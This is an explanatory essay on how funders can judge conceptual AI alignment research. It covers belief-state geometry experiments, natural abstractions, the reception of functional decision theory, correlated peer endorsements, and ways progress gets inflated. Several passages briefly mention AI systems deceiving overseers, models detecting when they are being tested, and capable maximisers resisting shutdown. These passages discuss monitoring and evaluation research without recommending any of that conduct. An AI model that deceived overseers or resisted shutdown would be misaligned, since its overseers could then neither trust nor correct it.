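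Regression can find patterns that aren't there, so Shai and colleagues ran several controls. The fractal emerged gradually during training, so the network's design alone didn't produce it. A regression fitted to 20% of the data worked about as well on the other 80%. When they shuffled the belief states so that each went with the wrong sequence, the regression put every point at the centre of the triangle.

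Still, the fractal can't rule out the most obvious alternative explanation, that the network stores only next-token probabilities. In Mess3, the belief state is a simple linear function of those probabilities, so a network that stored nothing else would show the same fractal.

A second process does separate the two accounts. It prints two random digits, then a third that shows whether they differed. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same probabilities for the next token. Distances inside the network closely matched distances between the true belief states (an R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) but poorly matched distances between next-token probabilities (0.31). Adam Shai later regretted leaving this experiment out of the forum post that first announced the work.

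The second experiment also shows that the theory's prediction was somewhat flexible. The pattern was missing from every individual layer, including the final one, and appeared only when the researchers combined them all. They explained that the final layer can drop distinctions that don't affect the next token. This is reasonable, but the theory hadn't specified where to look, so the prediction had more than one chance to succeed. The theory also doesn't require a linear pattern. Someone had built a transformer by hand that solved the same task perfectly without one. If the regression had failed, the researchers could have blamed the assumption of linearity and kept the theory.

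### Harder tests

In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) tested two accounts against each other. They combined five small processes into one stream, so that each token encoded one output from every process. The network was not told that there were five processes. It could track all the combinations together, which takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, or track each process separately, which takes 5 × 2 = 10. After training, about 10 dimensions held 95% of the variation in the network's activity. The main network had only 120 dimensions, too few for the full joint version, but larger networks with 480 gave similar results, which is stronger evidence.

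In *Beliefs in feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) tested processes that react to each other's outputs. They could read the belief about each process from the network with an R² of at least 0.992. When they replaced the network's belief about one process with a belief from a different sequence, the gap between its predictions and those the new belief implied shrank by about 98%. This is evidence that the network uses the beliefs, which the 2024 experiments hadn't tested. But the replacement worked less well for some of the processes they tried.

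All these networks were small and had been trained on the process in question. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, instead gave six existing language models sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 processes, most of them newly invented. The models had to infer each process from the sequence itself. The best R² for reading belief states from the models' activity was between 0.83 and 0.99. In two of the four families of processes, the activity contained more information about beliefs than next-token probabilities could account for. Results for a third family were mixed. In the fourth, Mess3, there was no extra information, as the theory requires.

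The high R² values are weaker evidence than they look, because sequences with only short-range patterns often gave surprisingly high values too. Balcells and colleagues also chose processes that the models could predict well. When they inserted a different belief, the model's predictions shifted to match, but the part of the belief that concerns only the next token could have caused the shift.

For ordinary text, nobody knows the true hidden states. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched the language model Gemma-2-9B for groups of features that formed a triangle or a similar shape. The main test was whether a position within the shape predicted the next token better than any single feature did. Five of 13 candidate groups passed at least one version of the test, and none of three randomly assembled groups did. One of the five seemed to distinguish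 first, second and third person, although an AI evaluator couldn't reliably recognise text from the second-person corner. Levinson calls the evidence preliminary.

Most of this work comes from Simplex, a research organisation that Shai co-founded, or from people with ties to it. Levinson had a Simplex scholarship, and two of Ehrlich's coauthors had worked on the five-process paper. A serious attempt by outsiders to disprove the theory would be more useful than another success from these connected researchers.

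### The wrong fractal

The original theory describes an ideal observer who updates a belief after each token. A transformer can't work quite like that, because its attention mechanism, which gathers information from earlier tokens, handles all positions at once. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) found the expected fractal at the end of a transformer trained on Mess3. Partway through, just after attention, they found a different, unexpected fractal that didn't fit the original theory.

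They could have said that the theory applied only to the end of the network. Instead, they worked out what an observer could believe if it had to consider each earlier token separately and add up the results:

constrained belief = starting belief + sum over tokens of (belief given that token alone − starting belief)

This equation gives the shape of the unexpected fractal. It also implies that attention should be multiplied by 1 − 3x with each step back, where x is the chance of moving from one hidden state to a particular other one. If x is 0.15, the multiplier is 0.55, and attention to a token five steps further back should be about 5% as strong. The trained network's attention closely matched this pattern.

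Piotrowski and colleagues describe inspecting the attention mechanism before they present the equation, so some of their predictions may be explanations of things they had already seen. But the parameter x determines the rate at which attention weakens, so nobody can adjust the rate to fit the data, and anyone can test the equation by training a network with another value of x. In a progress report, Simplex (2025) compared four versions of Mess3 and found that the revised theory worked well, though not perfectly, for the intermediate fractals.

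Simplex's early work implied that a network's activity should lie within a triangle or its equivalent in more dimensions. In another revision, Simplex widened the theory to allow other shapes, including some from quantum computing. A theory that allows more shapes is harder to refute, so this change alone would have made later successes less informative. But Simplex also tested the wider theory on processes that would need infinitely many ordinary hidden states but only a few of the new kind, and found that the networks used the new kind.

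### Natural abstractions

John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is much broader and harder to test. According to LessWrong's *Natural Abstraction*, the hypothesis is that only a small amount of information about most systems matters far away from them. For example, someone across the room from a kettle may care about its temperature but not the position of each molecule. Under the hypothesis, these summaries are also the concepts people use, and many different kinds of mind will learn roughly the same ones. If so, people might be able to translate an AI's concepts into their own. In *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth argues that something like this must often be true for science to work as it does.

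Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, made part of the idea exact. Take two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, and a summary Λ, which might be a temperature. Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ). Once someone knows Λ, neither part reveals anything more about the other.
- Redundancy: H(Λ | X₁) and H(Λ | X₂) are both zero, or close to it. H measures remaining uncertainty, so either part alone is enough to work out Λ.

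The temperature of a gas at equilibrium meets both conditions for two large, well-separated chunks of the gas. The bias of a die mediates between two rolls, but one roll doesn't reveal it. The colour of a bicycle in a photograph may be visible in every small patch of the bicycle, but it doesn't mediate between the patches if they also share something else, such as the lighting.

Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, and each has a concept that explains everything the two parts share. Wentworth and Lorell proved that if Alice's concept is a natural latent, meaning it can also be recovered from either part alone, then Bob's concept contains enough information to determine it. This is because Bob's concept accounts for everything the parts have in common, including Alice's concept. They also proved that only a natural latent gives Alice this guarantee, because Bob's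 concept could be X₁ itself, or X₂, so Alice's must be recoverable from either.

The theorem doesn't predict that any particular network will contain a natural latent. Sometimes none exists, and Alice and Bob might not make the same predictions or divide the world into the same parts. Even when the theorem applies, Bob's concept may contain Alice's in a form that nobody can extract in practice.

As evidence that minds do converge, Wentworth and Lorell point out that babies can learn a word from a handful of examples, so they must already have most of the concept. They add that neural networks seem to contain many concepts people recognise, and that researchers can often merge separately trained networks. They also cite a 2024 finding by Huh and colleagues that different networks develop similar internal representations.

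Other theories also predict much of this. Today's networks learn from the same kinds of human-made text and photographs, and their designers use similar methods, so they might develop similar representations even if the world favoured no particular concepts. Computational mechanics also predicts convergence, because any two networks that predict the same process perfectly must distinguish the same belief states. Recurrent networks, which have a quite different design from transformers, show the same belief-state patterns. Neither explanation requires natural latents, so similar representations do little to favour Wentworth's hypothesis over these alternatives.

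The exact definition makes a better test possible. Researchers could build data sets with and without a natural latent, then train networks of very different designs on each. The hypothesis would gain support if the networks predicted equally well in both cases but agreed much more closely when a natural latent existed. Wentworth and Lorell have proposed looking for natural latents in existing data by searching for three variables, each of which mediates between the other two.

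So far, most of the progress has been mathematical. In *Natural Abstractions*, Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023) wrote out formal proofs of several of Wentworth's results and criticised the agenda's progress, methods and relevance to alignment. In April 2025, Wentworth and Lorell offered $500 for a proof of a conjecture about two versions of the definition of a natural latent, one that allows irrelevant random noise and one that doesn't. They conjectured that whenever the noisy kind approximately exists, the noise-free kind does too, with a comparable error.

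That August they published their own proof, *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, and expected nearly all their later work on natural latents to build on it. One step was invalid, and they couldn't repair it. They said so in the title of the post, and a new proof followed in August 2026. A funder can give them credit for correcting the record so visibly, but even a correct proof can't show which concepts neural networks learn.

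### Does success on a small model support the alignment claim?

Simplex makes a descriptive claim, that networks trained to predict sequences represent belief states in certain patterns, and an alignment claim, that knowing this will help make AI safer. In *Understanding intelligence*, an interview published by Simplex's funder Astera, Mahalingam (2025) says that understanding how AI systems represent the world is a critical component of AI safety. The experiments directly support only the descriptive claim, because a network trained on Mess3 has no opportunity to deceive anyone and a safety method that failed on it would cause no harm.

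More experiments of this kind could provide much stronger evidence that the theory describes large models well, but they would not show that such a description would make AI safer.

In every experiment described here except Levinson's search through Gemma, the researchers knew the correct belief state for each sequence and could fit a regression to it. This reliance on known belief states is an obstacle to using the theory for safety, because in ELK people can't label the cases that matter most. A regression fitted to the other cases might find a human simulator instead of the network's own belief state.

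A more relevant prediction would be about something an overseer needs to know. For example, Simplex could predict where a model represents whether it is being tested, then check whether a monitor built from the theory catches cases that ordinary monitors miss. Shai reviewed the original forum post, *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, about 600 days after it appeared, and called the research programme a bet that could fail to be useful at scale. He also wrote that Simplex had depended heavily on the post to raise money and attract staff. Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Alignment Project have since supported the work on language models.

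### Theories that make no near-term predictions

Dewey thought that a theory useful for advanced AI should already be somewhat useful for current systems. Wentworth's approach suggests a partial reply. In his 2025 update to *The Plan*, he argues that trial and error doesn't usually work well until theory has narrowed the options. He plans to get feedback by checking his mathematics against ordinary physical systems, so a theory of abstraction could be tested on gases long before anyone can use it on an AI.

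This is a good answer to someone who insists on predictions about AI, but it doesn't remove the need for predictions. Physicists already knew that temperature was a useful summary of a gas, so the gas example shows only that the definition handles a clear case. The evidence would be much better if the definition picked out a variable in a system where nobody had noticed a useful one, and experiments then confirmed that the variable was useful.

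Other useful work isn't meant to predict what AI systems will do. The requirements for corrigibility describe how an AI should behave, and a counterexample such as the human simulator describes only a possible result of training. It would be a mistake to reject either for making no forecast.

A researcher who says that a theory is too immature for current networks to count against it can't also cite those networks as support when they seem to agree with it. A funder can ask that researcher what the first testable prediction will be and which results must come first. For some agendas, that prediction may come too late to help with a grant decision. Wentworth, for example, expects to remain mostly focused on foundations until very late, even if powerful AI arrives soon.

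## What does approval by other researchers show?

When a theory's first real test is years away, a funder can still look at what other researchers do with it. Their responses involve very different amounts of effort and risk. A forum vote takes a second, and a citation takes only a sentence, which may express disagreement. An expert who publicly endorses a result has usually read it and risks some of their reputation. A researcher who spends a year building on someone else's definition loses that year if the definition is bad.

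Researchers often approve of work they have only skimmed, so weak work is almost as likely to get this kind of approval as strong work. Approval is better evidence when the person giving it actually gives up or risks something, such as the time spent building on the work. Someone whose salary comes from a grant for the agenda risks much less by building on it.

### Forum votes and second thoughts

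A lot of conceptual alignment research first appears on LessWrong or on the Alignment Forum, a linked site for alignment researchers. Readers vote posts up or down, and the total is called karma. Each winter, LessWrong also runs an annual review of posts that are by then one to two years old, which it compares to peer review:

1. Members nominate posts. A post needs two positive votes to continue.
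2. For a month, members write reviews. A post needs at least one to reach the final vote.
3. Members vote again, from a budget of 500 points. A vote of strength 1 ("good") costs 1 point, strength 4 ("important") costs 10, and strength 9 ("extremely important") costs 45.

A review vote of strength n uses n(n + 1)/2 points, so a member has enough points for only 11 of the strongest votes. Karma votes use no points, so a strong review vote is better evidence of approval than a strong karma vote.

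According to *Voting Results for the 2024 Review*, members nominated only 671 of the 4,826 posts from 2024, and 196 got a review and a positive total. The top 50 entered the site's "best of" collection. Only 363 people voted, and most of them cast fewer than six votes. In *Voting Results for the 2022 Review*, 161 of the 168 finalists had a positive total in the final round. A positive total in that round therefore means very little by itself, and the ranking is a better guide for funders.

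Early votes predict the later ones only loosely. In the first review, of posts from 2018, the correlation between finalists' karma and their review totals was about 0.36, or 0.43 without one post that voters had marked down because of its author. A rough comparison on the Effective Altruism Forum, which ran a similar review of older posts, gave 0.47. At these levels, karma accounts for about a fifth of the variation in the later votes. The LessWrong figure would probably be higher if it covered all posts and not just finalists. But many of the same people voted both times, so even a perfect correlation wouldn't show that they were right. A better test would compare karma with a separate estimate of each post's impact. *What is the relationship between impact and EA Forum karma* makes this comparison, but for only ten posts, all prizewinners.

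The result also depends on who votes. In the review of posts from 2020, a tool for estimating the risk of catching Covid had a huge lead overall, but Alignment Forum members clearly preferred a draft report on when advanced AI might arrive.

The annual review is not very good at finding popular work that is wrong. A commenter on *Are we full of bullshit?*, which announced the review of 2024's posts, proposed an "anti-review" of posts that many people loved but turned out to be false or badly confused. Another replied that anyone can find candidates by looking for posts with high karma and poor review results. A third pointed out that critics face an awkward incentive, because writing the first review of a post helps it into the final vote.

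The written reviews are more useful to a funder than the scores. LessWrong asks reviewers to describe how a post changed their plans or which misunderstandings it caused, rather than just call it great or overrated. Readers learned much more from Adam Shai's frank assessment of Simplex's work, written nearly two years after the original post, than from the post's karma.

### Dewey's missing advocates

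In his 2017 assessment of MIRI's agent-design work, Daniel Dewey counted it as a weakness that the work had fewer strong advocates among AI researchers than he would have expected if it were very promising. He thought that good basic science of AI should win over a reasonable number of outsiders, even if its style was unfamiliar to them, and that work that applied to current systems should interest them even more.

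Dewey considered whether researchers had ignored MIRI for social reasons, since it worked outside universities and wrote in an unusual way. He believed this explained some, but not enough, of the lack of interest. Academics had taken up other MIRI topics, including corrigibility, and Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher, had made aligning AI's values a central theme of his work. Open Philanthropy's technical advisors had also discussed the agent-design work with Dewey at length and had not found it convincing. He said their assessment was probably his biggest single piece of evidence.

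He was right to give the advisors so much weight, because a lack of enthusiasm is informative mainly when it comes from people who have studied the work. Suppose a careful reader has a 10% chance of becoming a strong advocate if an agenda is promising and a 2% chance if it isn't. If ten independent readers study it and none becomes an advocate, the likelihood ratio is 0.9¹⁰/0.98¹⁰, or about 0.43, and a funder who gave the agenda a 20% chance of being promising would lower that to about 10%. If only one person has studied it, the estimate falls only to about 19%, and a lack of enthusiasm among researchers who haven't read the papers lowers it very little further.

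Dewey said he didn't know how many advocates it would take to change his mind, and that it would depend on who they were and why they were interested. Later that year, Open Philanthropy made its larger grant after a single excellent review.

He also raised the best argument he knew against his own reasoning. He was "pretty sure" that MIRI's work on decision theory, the study of how to choose rationally, was a very significant step forward in philosophy, yet it had far fewer advocates among professional philosophers than he would have expected. He kept his high opinion of that work and blamed social dynamics and poor communication for the lack of advocates. He might have reason to treat the rest of MIRI's research the same way.

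He answered that he had other evidence about the decision theory. He had talked to a very small number of philosophers who had seriously evaluated it, and he knew of no good objections. He had nothing similar for the rest of the agent-design work.

This distinction is sensible in principle, because the opinion of a few careful readers can outweigh the indifference of many people who haven't looked. But philosophers who put serious time into something their colleagues ignore were probably sympathetic to begin with. The lack of good objections may also have resulted from low uptake, since people rarely publish objections to work they haven't read.

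### What became of the decision theory

Later in 2017, *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) gave philosophers a full account to criticise. The theory, FDT, is easiest to explain with Newcomb's problem. A player can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and a second box, which always holds $1,000. Someone who is very good at predicting choices has already put $1 million in the closed box if she expected the player to take only that box, and nothing if she expected them to take both. According to causal decision theory, the standard view, the player should take both, because the choice can't change what is already in the closed box. According to FDT, the player should choose whichever output of their decision procedure would turn out best, given that the prediction depends on the same procedure, and so should take only the closed box. If the predictions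 are 99% accurate, people who take only the closed box average $990,000 and people who take both average $11,000.

A philosophy journal rejected Yudkowsky and Soares's paper on functional decision theory (FDT). The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, one of its referees, published his reasons in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). He had recommended major revisions, but the editors rejected the paper because it had already been through one round. Schwarz thought some of FDT's advice was insane, but he didn't count that against publication, since papers in journals rarely convince him. He agreed that the paper made a significant point, but complained that it was unclear, didn't place itself correctly in the existing literature and didn't support its main claims with coherent arguments. In particular, FDT requires working out what would happen if a mathematical function gave an output that it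 doesn't give. Yudkowsky and Soares hadn't explained how to do this, and called it the main open question.

*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (MacAskill, 2019) adds a counterexample in which a player must take one of two open boxes. The left-hand box contains a bomb that will burn the player to death, and the right-hand box is empty but costs $100 to take. A predictor who is wrong once in a trillion trillion times put the bomb there because she expected the player to choose the right-hand box. Under FDT, the player should take the box with the bomb, because a player whose decision procedure chooses left will almost never find a bomb there and so will almost always save $100. MacAskill thought no plausible theory could recommend burning to death when the player can see the bomb.

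Dewey could therefore no longer have relied on an absence of good objections. But his suspicion about communication got some support when *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020), which presents FDT, passed peer review at the *Journal of Philosophy* with an academic philosopher, Ben Levinstein, as coauthor.

Publication doesn't seem to have won functional decision theory (FDT) many supporters. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, by a critic, puts the number of academic decision theorists who accept FDT at zero. The critic originally counted Levinstein but then removed him, although the University of Illinois' *Ben Levinstein* page describes him as a proponent "on some days".

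FDT has had more success as something to work on:

- *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) explored how people and other agents who followed FDT would behave.
- *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) restated FDT in the kind of diagram that Kenton and colleagues used to define agents. It concluded that FDT would need something like a formal theory of logical causality.
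- Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, took up the problem of supposing something mathematically impossible.
- *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) called FDT an interesting alternative, but argued against it. Its supporters often point out that followers of causal decision theory end up poorer, and the paper argued that in a realistic version of Newcomb's problem this would count equally against FDT.

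A citation count would treat all four as the same kind of success. It would also be misleading because philosophers cite each other so little. A guest post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous put their field near the bottom for citation rates. Schwarz, MacAskill and the 2023 paper all identified the same missing piece, and Kocurek then worked on it. That is more informative than a citation count, because people don't usually try to repair a theory they consider worthless.

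Paul Christiano, quoted in *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment*, had another explanation for the low uptake. He thought much of the disagreement was about what decision theory is for. Philosophers mostly ask which act is rational for someone already in a situation, while an AI developer might ask what kind of agent to build. Schwarz accepted that purely selfish agents might do better over a lifetime in a world like this one if they followed FDT, but he would rather build an agent that follows causal decision theory and cares about others. If Christiano is right, philosophers' rejection of FDT is weaker evidence about its value for AI safety than it seems.

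This history weakens Dewey's counter-case. There were good objections to the decision theory, and few philosophers accepted it even after it appeared in a respected journal, so poor communication can't have been the whole problem. His original inference about agent design is therefore somewhat more convincing. He may still have been right to admire the theory, because work can raise an important problem without solving it.

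### Why ten endorsements may be worth two

Approval counts for less when the people giving it tend to make the same mistakes. Alignment researchers often read the same forums, learn from the same mentors, depend on the same few funders and see each other's opinions before forming their own.

Suppose n people judge a piece of work. Their errors have the same variance, σ², and any two people's errors have a correlation of r. The variance of their average judgment is σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. With independent judges it would be σ² divided by their number, so the group is only as accurate as this many independent judges:

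effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With ten endorsements and r = 0.5, this is 10/5.5, or about 1.8. The values of r here are illustrations, not measurements:

| Endorsements | r | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 2.5 |

The effective number of endorsements can't exceed 1/r, however many a funder collects. In this example, endorsements from three people with different backgrounds are stronger evidence than endorsements from a hundred people in one circle.

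The correlation in the formula is between people's errors, not their verdicts. Ten mathematicians can agree because a proof is plainly correct, and that is no concern unless all ten would also approve a bad definition because it came from a respected colleague.

Divisions within alignment research make approval by other researchers harder to interpret. In the discussion of *Review AI Alignment posts* (2023), a call for more peer review in the field, Rohin Shah argued that anyone could hope to find work of uncontroversial value only within particular subgroups, such as people working on debate. If a funder asks only debate researchers about a debate paper, even ten favourable answers may mostly reflect their existing support for debate as an approach.

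LessWrong's rules may also increase the correlation. The site weights each member's review votes by how much their strongest ordinary vote counts, which grows with karma. People whose posts the community already likes therefore have more influence over which posts it honours. This may give more weight to expertise, but also to shared taste.

### Funding loops and neglected outsiders

Funding can create the citations and votes that later seem to justify it. For example, a grant might pay five researchers to work on an agenda for two years. If each writes two papers a year that cite the agenda's founding paper, that paper gains 20 citations. The researchers may also vote for each other's posts. Another funder might see the citations and make a second grant, even though the citations show little more than that the researchers did what the first grant paid for.

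A funder can partly correct for this by excluding uptake by anyone paid through the agenda's grants, and by asking the remaining users what they would have done without the agenda. Uptake is most convincing when it came before the funding or from people who had other options.

The loop can also work against an agenda. Dewey treated the low uptake of MIRI's agent-design work as evidence of low quality. He also thought it made the work less useful for attracting people to AI safety, which was where he expected most of the value of Open Philanthropy's technical grants to come from. Both were reasons for less funding, which would have left fewer people to take up the work. But he supported some of this work anyway, partly to give other AI researchers a chance to encounter it and become advocates.

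A funder who relies on approval within a community will also miss good work from outside it. A mathematician with no LessWrong account gets no karma, and MIRI, conversely, struggled to get approval from academic philosophers. LessWrong's review of 2021's posts accepted work from elsewhere, but the organisers hadn't promoted this option much. When nobody relevant has read something, its lack of uptake is almost no evidence about its quality, so the funder has to pay someone to read it.

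### Getting more independent judgments

Shah doubted that a review process would do much for alignment research, because he thought reviewers would need better judgment than the authors to catch errors. Someone replied that reviewers "need only tend to make different mistakes, not fewer mistakes". Shah accepted the point, though he still didn't expect reviewers to catch much. The reply is a good guide to choosing reviewers. A complexity theorist who knows little about AI risk may be a useful third reviewer for a debate paper, even if another debate researcher knows more about the subject.

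It also helps to collect opinions before reviewers talk to each other. LessWrong's first annual review hid authors' names and put posts in random order. According to a comment on *The 2023 LessWrong Review the basic ask*, the organisers later cared more about helping people sort through the posts efficiently, partly because readers learn who wrote a post as soon as they open it. A funder assessing five papers could still remove the names, although reviewers in a small field will often guess them.

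Most outsiders need a reason to spend days on unfamiliar work. Shimi, Collman and Perret, in *Reviews for the Alignment Forum*, reviewed forum posts to see what peer review of alignment research might look like. Others in the 2023 discussion wanted a journal that paid for careful reviews, and one worried about cliques that "individually feel good about their work" and ignore everyone else's concerns. *An alignment journal coming soon* announced a journal that pays reviewers and attaches their names to their reviews. Signing reviews encourages care, but it might also make reviewers gentler with people they will meet again.

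The journal could be particularly useful to funders because it plans to publish more than the decision to accept a paper. *An alignment journal features and policies* (2026) describes a plan for a reviewer of each accepted paper to write a public summary of its strengths, weaknesses and relation to earlier work. The journal's organisers have also described giving reviewers an AI-written report on the paper, but only after they submit their own first report, so that the AI's report doesn't sway them. Ten reports from one model would add little to a single report, because their errors would probably be highly correlated.

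A funder can commission reviews itself instead of waiting for a journal. Paying three specialists from different fields $2,000 each would cost $6,000, far less than the Alignment Project's smallest grant. The funder should also record how many people it approached, how many declined and why, because an expert who chose to stop after ten pages has also given an opinion, which a list of endorsements would leave out.

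## How can conceptual progress be faked or inflated?

A paper can mislead a funder even when every statement in it is true and the funder pays good reviewers. This happens when a small result appears next to a large claim and readers assume the result supports the claim. Mathematics makes this mistake easier because few readers work through it, and the rest have to trust the surrounding prose.

### Mathiness

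The word "mathiness" comes from economics. *Mathiness in the Theory of Economic Growth* (Romer, 2015) used it for writing that mixes words and symbols, as real mathematical theory does, but leaves "ample room for slippage" between them. Similar slippage can occur between theoretical claims and claims about the world.

Romer compared two variables to show the difference. In Robert Solow's theory of growth, the word "capital" matched a term in the equations, a figure in national accounts and physical things such as machines. Ellen McGrattan and Edward Prescott's theory used "location", which had no unit of measurement and referred to nothing observable. They assumed, without explanation, that a country's supply of location is proportional to its population. Romer asked whether an extra 70-year-old retiree adds as much location as an extra five-year-old, a question the equations don't cover.

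Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, found the same habit in AI research. (Jacob Steinhardt had been one of Open Philanthropy's advisors in the MIRI review.) They used "mathiness" to describe writing that tangles formal and informal claims, so that vague definitions hide problems in the theory and apparent technical depth makes weak arguments look stronger. A common form is the spurious theorem, which lends authority to a paper without supporting its main claim. Their example is the paper that introduced Adam, a popular method for training neural networks. It included a theorem about convex problems, which are shaped like a bowl with a single lowest region, but the paper was mainly about non-convex ones. The proof also turned out to be wrong.

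When Zachary Lipton was a PhD student, an experienced colleague advised him to put more equations in a paper because reviewers tend to read them as a sign of depth.

Mathematics isn't a bad sign in itself. *Research Reproducibility as a Survival Analysis* (2020) examined how long it took to reproduce the results of machine learning papers. Papers with more proofs took less time, up to about one proof for every two pages. Papers with up to five equations a page also took less time than papers with none. These are only correlations, and they concern results that someone could reproduce by running code.

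Romer worried most that readers who had wasted enough time on mathiness would stop checking any paper with symbols in it. Authors would then have no reason to do the hard work of connecting symbols to words. A funder who pays the same for papers with and without that work also gives authors an incentive to skip it.

### Does an irrelevant equation impress people?

Kimmo Eriksson tested this directly in *The nonsense math effect* (2012). He recruited 200 American adults online, all of whom reported having a postgraduate degree and experience reading research. Each participant read the abstracts of two published papers, one about food sharing among foragers and one about how a criminal record affects job applications, and rated the quality of the research in each from 0 to 100.

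One of the two abstracts, chosen at random, had an extra sentence at the end describing a mathematical model of "sequential effects", with an equation taken from an unrelated paper on reaction times. The equation's symbols did not correspond to anything in either abstract.

| Field of degree | Participants | Average rating advantage of the abstract with the equation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 |
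| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 |
| All | 200 | 4.7 |

The overall effect was small, about a fifth of a standard deviation, but statistically significant, as were the differences between fields. The effect was at least as strong among people who had read more than 100 research reports as among those who had read 10 to 100.

The result for scientists is only weakly reassuring, because with 69 people and ratings that varied this much, the true effect could be anywhere from about −6 to +3 points. Scientists may still slightly favor equations. The medical group was too small to support much of a conclusion. Eriksson also didn't test whether mathematical training explained the difference between groups, and people with science degrees differ from others in many other ways. Most of the participants had a master's degree and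 spent about five minutes on the task for 50 cents, which is very different from reviewing a grant.

Nobody seems to have published a direct replication. The closest evidence is about a similar effect, in which people prefer scientific explanations that contain irrelevant information from a more basic science. FORRT's replication database entry, *The seductive allure is a reductive allure*, lists one attempt, which failed. But that attempt also didn't find a clear preference for good explanations over bad ones, which had been a particularly strong result in the original study, so it may just have been a poor test.

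Eriksson's experiment therefore gives donors without technical training a reason to be careful. It is less informative about expert reviewers, because the mathematics in an inflated alignment paper is usually meaningful and often correct, but the text overstates what it shows.

### Criticism of formalism in alignment writing

The best-documented case concerns "coherence theorems", which AI safety writers had cited for about 15 years. On the usual account, these theorems show that an agent that doesn't act as if it maximises expected utility (its average score across possible outcomes) may choose an option that is worse, by its own standards, than another available one. The argument is that a very capable AI wouldn't make such choices, so it would be a maximiser, and maximisers are likely to resist being shut down.

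In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley examined the theorems cited for the claim that agents who don't maximise expected utility are liable to make bad choices, and reported that none of them states this. The best-known, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, shows that an agent can be described as maximising expected utility exactly when its preferences satisfy four axioms, and does not address bad choices. Another, the complete class theorem, does concern bad choices, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete, meaning that between any two options the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent.

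Preferences can easily be incomplete. A person might have no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, and still have none if a dollar is added to the egg. If she were indifferent between the egg and the album, she would prefer the egg with the dollar. The standard warning is that she could trade the egg and the dollar for the album, then the album for the egg alone, and end up a dollar poorer. Thornley answers that she can refuse any option worse than one she has already turned down. This rule prevents the loss and never makes her act against a preference.

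A commenter replied that any English version of a theorem leaves out some assumptions, and that people had already criticised this one. That is a fair defence of a loose summary, but the commenter accepted that critics can object when the missing assumption limits where the theorem applies. Here, the missing assumption excludes the agents in dispute. Anyone could have found the gap by looking up the theorems.

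*Agent foundations reminds me of continental philosophy* contains a vaguer complaint about Andrew Critch's work on "boundaries", from someone who had recently started working on alignment. Critch's work begins with an employee keeping work separate from personal life, and later defines a boundary using Markov blankets, which are sets of variables that separate the inside of a system from the outside. The critic liked the informal idea but thought it was too approximate for such a precise definition. This is weaker evidence of inflation than Thornley's, because the critic didn't identify a false conclusion that anyone had drawn from the definition. One commenter also saw a tension in accusing a field of both too little rigour and too much formalism.

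Some criticism that sounds similar is about relevance. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* describes ARC's agenda as trying to solve alignment with "galaxy-brained math proofs". Proofs can be irrelevant to real AI even if they are described accurately.

A contributor to *Which AI safety research agendas are the most promising* defended formalism, calling good mathematics the best high-level proxy for deep ideas that will last, but added that telling good mathematics from bad requires a strong inside view. Most funders don't have one, so they can't use the proxy without help.

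### Other ways to inflate progress

Perhaps the simplest way to fake progress is to rename a known idea. Suppose a researcher published a theory of "oversight horizons", meaning the hardest claims that a judge with limited time can check. Complexity theorists have spent decades studying what such a judge can check. The new name could be useful if it led alignment researchers to the old theorems, but a researcher who doesn't mention them takes credit for other people's work.

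A researcher can also prove an easy claim but present it as a harder one. Romer's example is a paper by Robert Lucas and Benjamin Moll, which described two models of economic growth as "observationally equivalent". In one model, growth settles at a steady rate. In the other, growth eventually reaches the same rate, but if new knowledge arrives rarely enough, it is close to zero on any date when someone could measure it. Lucas and Moll compared the models in the limit of infinite time, where the two models agree. Many guarantees in alignment theory, including those for logical inductors, are about the long run, so a reviewer should look out for this.

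Sometimes a paper's conclusion is hidden in its assumptions. Romer objected to the paper "Perfectly Competitive Innovation" because it assumes that an innovator must accept a given price, even though the innovator starts out as the only seller of a new product. Such a seller would normally choose its own price, so the competitive behaviour in the model comes from the assumption. A similar case in alignment might be a proof that an AI never deceives its overseers, in a model where the AI can only report what it believes.

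Changing the goal afterwards is harder to spot from the final paper. Lipton and Steinhardt point out that "reading comprehension" was once a grand challenge for AI but had come to mean making accurate predictions on particular datasets. Similarly, a researcher might apply for a grant to develop a way to detect deception, then submit a final report that classifies types of deception. Good researchers change direction when they learn something, and the classification may be useful. But the change inflates progress if the report doesn't mention the original goal, which the funder can check by rereading the application.

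Splitting one idea into many posts inflates apparent progress when funders count outputs. Suppose an idea has a likelihood ratio of 3 as evidence of progress. If it is published once, it should raise a funder's estimate of the probability of progress from 20% to 43%. If the author spreads it over five posts and the funder treats each as independent evidence, the ratio becomes 3⁵ = 243 and the estimate rises to 98%. There are honest reasons to write short posts, and splitting can backfire, as it did for the two MIRI papers that Soares considered one result.

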